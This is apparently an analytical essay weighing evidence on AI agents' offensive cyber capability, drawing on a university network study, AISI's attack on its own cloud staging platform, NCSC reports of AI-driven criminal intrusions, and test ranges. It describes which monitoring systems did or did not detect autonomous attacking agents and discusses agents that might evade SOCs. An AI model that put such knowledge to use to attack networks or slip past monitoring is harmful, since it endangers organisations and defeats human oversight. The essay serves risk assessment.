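The university's network was real, but the IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions that they would normally have blocked. The study therefore lacked a realistic defence, which is also Zero Energy's biggest omission. In addition, the study's goal was to find as many vulnerabilities as possible, not to take control of the whole network.

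The agents of 2025 are now out of date, and lack of persistence is no longer much of a limit. Codex stopped after less than 20 minutes and CyAgent after less than two hours, whereas GPT-6 Astra typically worked on Zero Energy for more than a day. Zero Energy provides less evidence about two other weaknesses, false reports and trouble with web pages that need a mouse. Only a new comparison on a live network would show how far those remain.

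### AISI's attack on its own platform

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, published in July 2026, describes two weeks in which staff used several models to attack a staging copy of the institute's own research platform. Engineers use a staging copy to test changes before they go live. This one ran in Amazon's cloud and held no real data. The attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other researchers' data or steal logins.

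Several models found and exploited critical flaws that nobody at AISI had known about. The most serious took five steps to exploit and let an ordinary user reach other users' work without any action by the victim. One model found this route for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers could follow the route once they saw it, but thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

This is strong evidence that agents can find routes that nobody planted, and it comes from a cloud system, which Zero Energy lacked. It is weaker evidence of how often they would succeed elsewhere, because AISI tested one platform and reports no success rate. Attacking the running system gave clearer results than only reading the source code. Models that only read the code produced the most reports of serious flaws, but many of these flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and experienced engineers had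 to sort through the reports.

The staging copy had the same monitoring as the live platform. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system detected some of it, including unexpected traffic and repeated attempts to take on other identities. Two companies facing the same agent could therefore have very different chances of noticing it. AISI describes no attempt by its staff to stop the agent, so the experiment measured detection but not response.

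### What real attackers have done

Criminal attacks provide evidence that experiments can't, because criminals choose real victims and face whatever defences those victims have. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC had seen this rise since September. The attackers used scaffolds designed for red-teaming, with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. One of these scaffolds, Artex, was reportedly used in an intrusion at the European Commission in October.

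The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses exploited in these attacks was new. Compared with people working without such tools, the agents were faster and cheaper, searched exhaustively and learned immediately from their failures. They were also noisy, so they were easy to detect, though the agency warned that later tools might be stealthier. It thought good basic security could have prevented nearly everything it had seen.

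The NCSC learns mostly about attacks that somebody noticed, so quiet intrusions are probably underrepresented. If agents carried out 50 noisy intrusions and 50 quiet ones, and victims noticed 90% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones, investigators would see 45 noisy attacks and only 5 quiet ones. Incident reports also don't show how many attempts failed. Many of these attackers used cheap models, so their results are weak evidence of what the strongest models could do.

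Three weeks earlier, the agency's annual review had reported that software makers were finding and fixing vulnerabilities at a rapidly rising rate, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). This calmer account is consistent with the later one if attackers were mainly using agents to exploit old, familiar weaknesses more often.

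### What only a range can do

The real-world evidence fills some of the gaps that operators complain about in ranges, but each source gives up something in return.

| Evidence | What it adds | What a range does better |
|---|---|---|
| Live university network | Thousands of machines and faults that nobody planted | Starts every run from the same state, with no danger to real users |
| AISI's staging copy | Accidental faults in a cloud system, with working monitoring | Gives comparable success rates for different models |
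| Reports of real attacks | Real victims, motives and responses | Records failures, and the model and budget behind each attempt |

Tests on real networks are hard to repeat. In the university study, the IT staff rightly fixed every vulnerability before publication, so a newer model would face a different network. For later tests, Lin and colleagues propose building runnable replicas, which would in effect be ranges copied from a real network.

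Irregular's *FrontierCyber* tries to combine the two approaches. It argues that occasional discoveries in real systems are hard to reproduce or compare, and are weak evidence of progress. Irregular instead gives models fixed goals on real systems, estimates the difficulty before each run and verifies any success. This removes the planted flaw, but the difficulty is then also an estimate, and experts can misjudge what is hard for a model.

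### Do ranges flatter agents or underrate them?

Those who think ranges overstate agents' abilities can point out that in nearly all this evidence, nobody stops a clumsy agent. AISI's better monitoring system detected its agent, the university's staff had to let suspicious actions through, and the NCSC found real AI-assisted attacks noisy. Agents may well be worst at stealth, which most ranges don't require. A range also gives the agent a clear goal that somebody has already judged worthwhile, while a thief has to work out what is valuable and how to profit from it. Incalmo's failure at the university suggests that some of the skill agents show on tidy networks doesn't carry over to untidy ones.

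The opposite argument is that results on a range understate what attackers could do on real networks, because organisations maintain their networks badly. All ten professionals at the university found at least one critical vulnerability, even though the network's owners scanned it for weaknesses every month. Experts who searched Zero Energy found no route through it, whereas there was a five-step route through AISI's own platform, even though AISI studies cyberattacks professionally. A larger, older network gives an attacker more such chances, and a criminal can add phishing, stolen passwords, internet access and human advice. The criminal can also spend more tokens, wait for a better model or choose an easier victim. On this view, AISI was right to call its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling".

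An attack succeeds only if the agent finds a route and nobody stops it first. Suppose an agent finds a route in half its runs on a hardened range with no defenders. In a company with a less secure network, it might find a route 90% of the time. If the company's security operations center (SOC) stops it in 70% of the attacks where it finds a route, the agent succeeds 27% of the time, and the range's 50% was too high an estimate. If the company has no SOC, the agent succeeds 90% of the time, and the estimate was far too low.

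The second case seems stronger for a small firm whose network nobody monitors, but the first seems stronger for a bank with an alert SOC, at least until somebody tests agents that can avoid detection.

### The NCSC's judgment

The NCSC, which had reviewed the range's design, gave its view of the Zero Energy results on the day AISI announced them, in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, by Peter Haigh. Its main judgment, as quoted in KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, was that it is "possible – perhaps likely" that the newest models could compromise a proportion of UK enterprise networks. The NCSC thought this particularly true of networks that don't meet Cyber Essentials, a British certificate for basic protections, or the more demanding Cyber Assessment Framework. It thought such attacks would probably be detectable, and said the results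 were not "proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation today".

This judgment supplies the third premise of the argument from success, because it specifies the kind of network at risk. The evidence from the university and from AISI's platform supports it, though it seems to understate the risk to poorly maintained networks. The phrase "a proportion" is too vague, since it would be correct whether the models could get into 2% of networks or 60%. The fact that attacks are detectable is also reassuring only if somebody acts on the alerts, which the government organisation in CISA's 2026 test failed to do.

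KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC expects open models to reach comparable skill during 2027, because they trail the leading models by about four to six months. Developers can't enforce safeguards on a model that anyone can download and alter, so results obtained with safeguards off will then show what ordinary criminals can use. The NCSC also thinks any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

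A trial with consenting companies could estimate the proportion. Suppose evaluators randomly picked 20 companies without Cyber Essentials, let an agent attack them under an operator's supervision, and didn't warn the staff who handle alerts. If the agent took over six of the networks, the true share would probably lie between about 12% and 54%. That range is wide, but it would rule out 2%. Companies that agree to such a trial may also be better protected than those that refuse.
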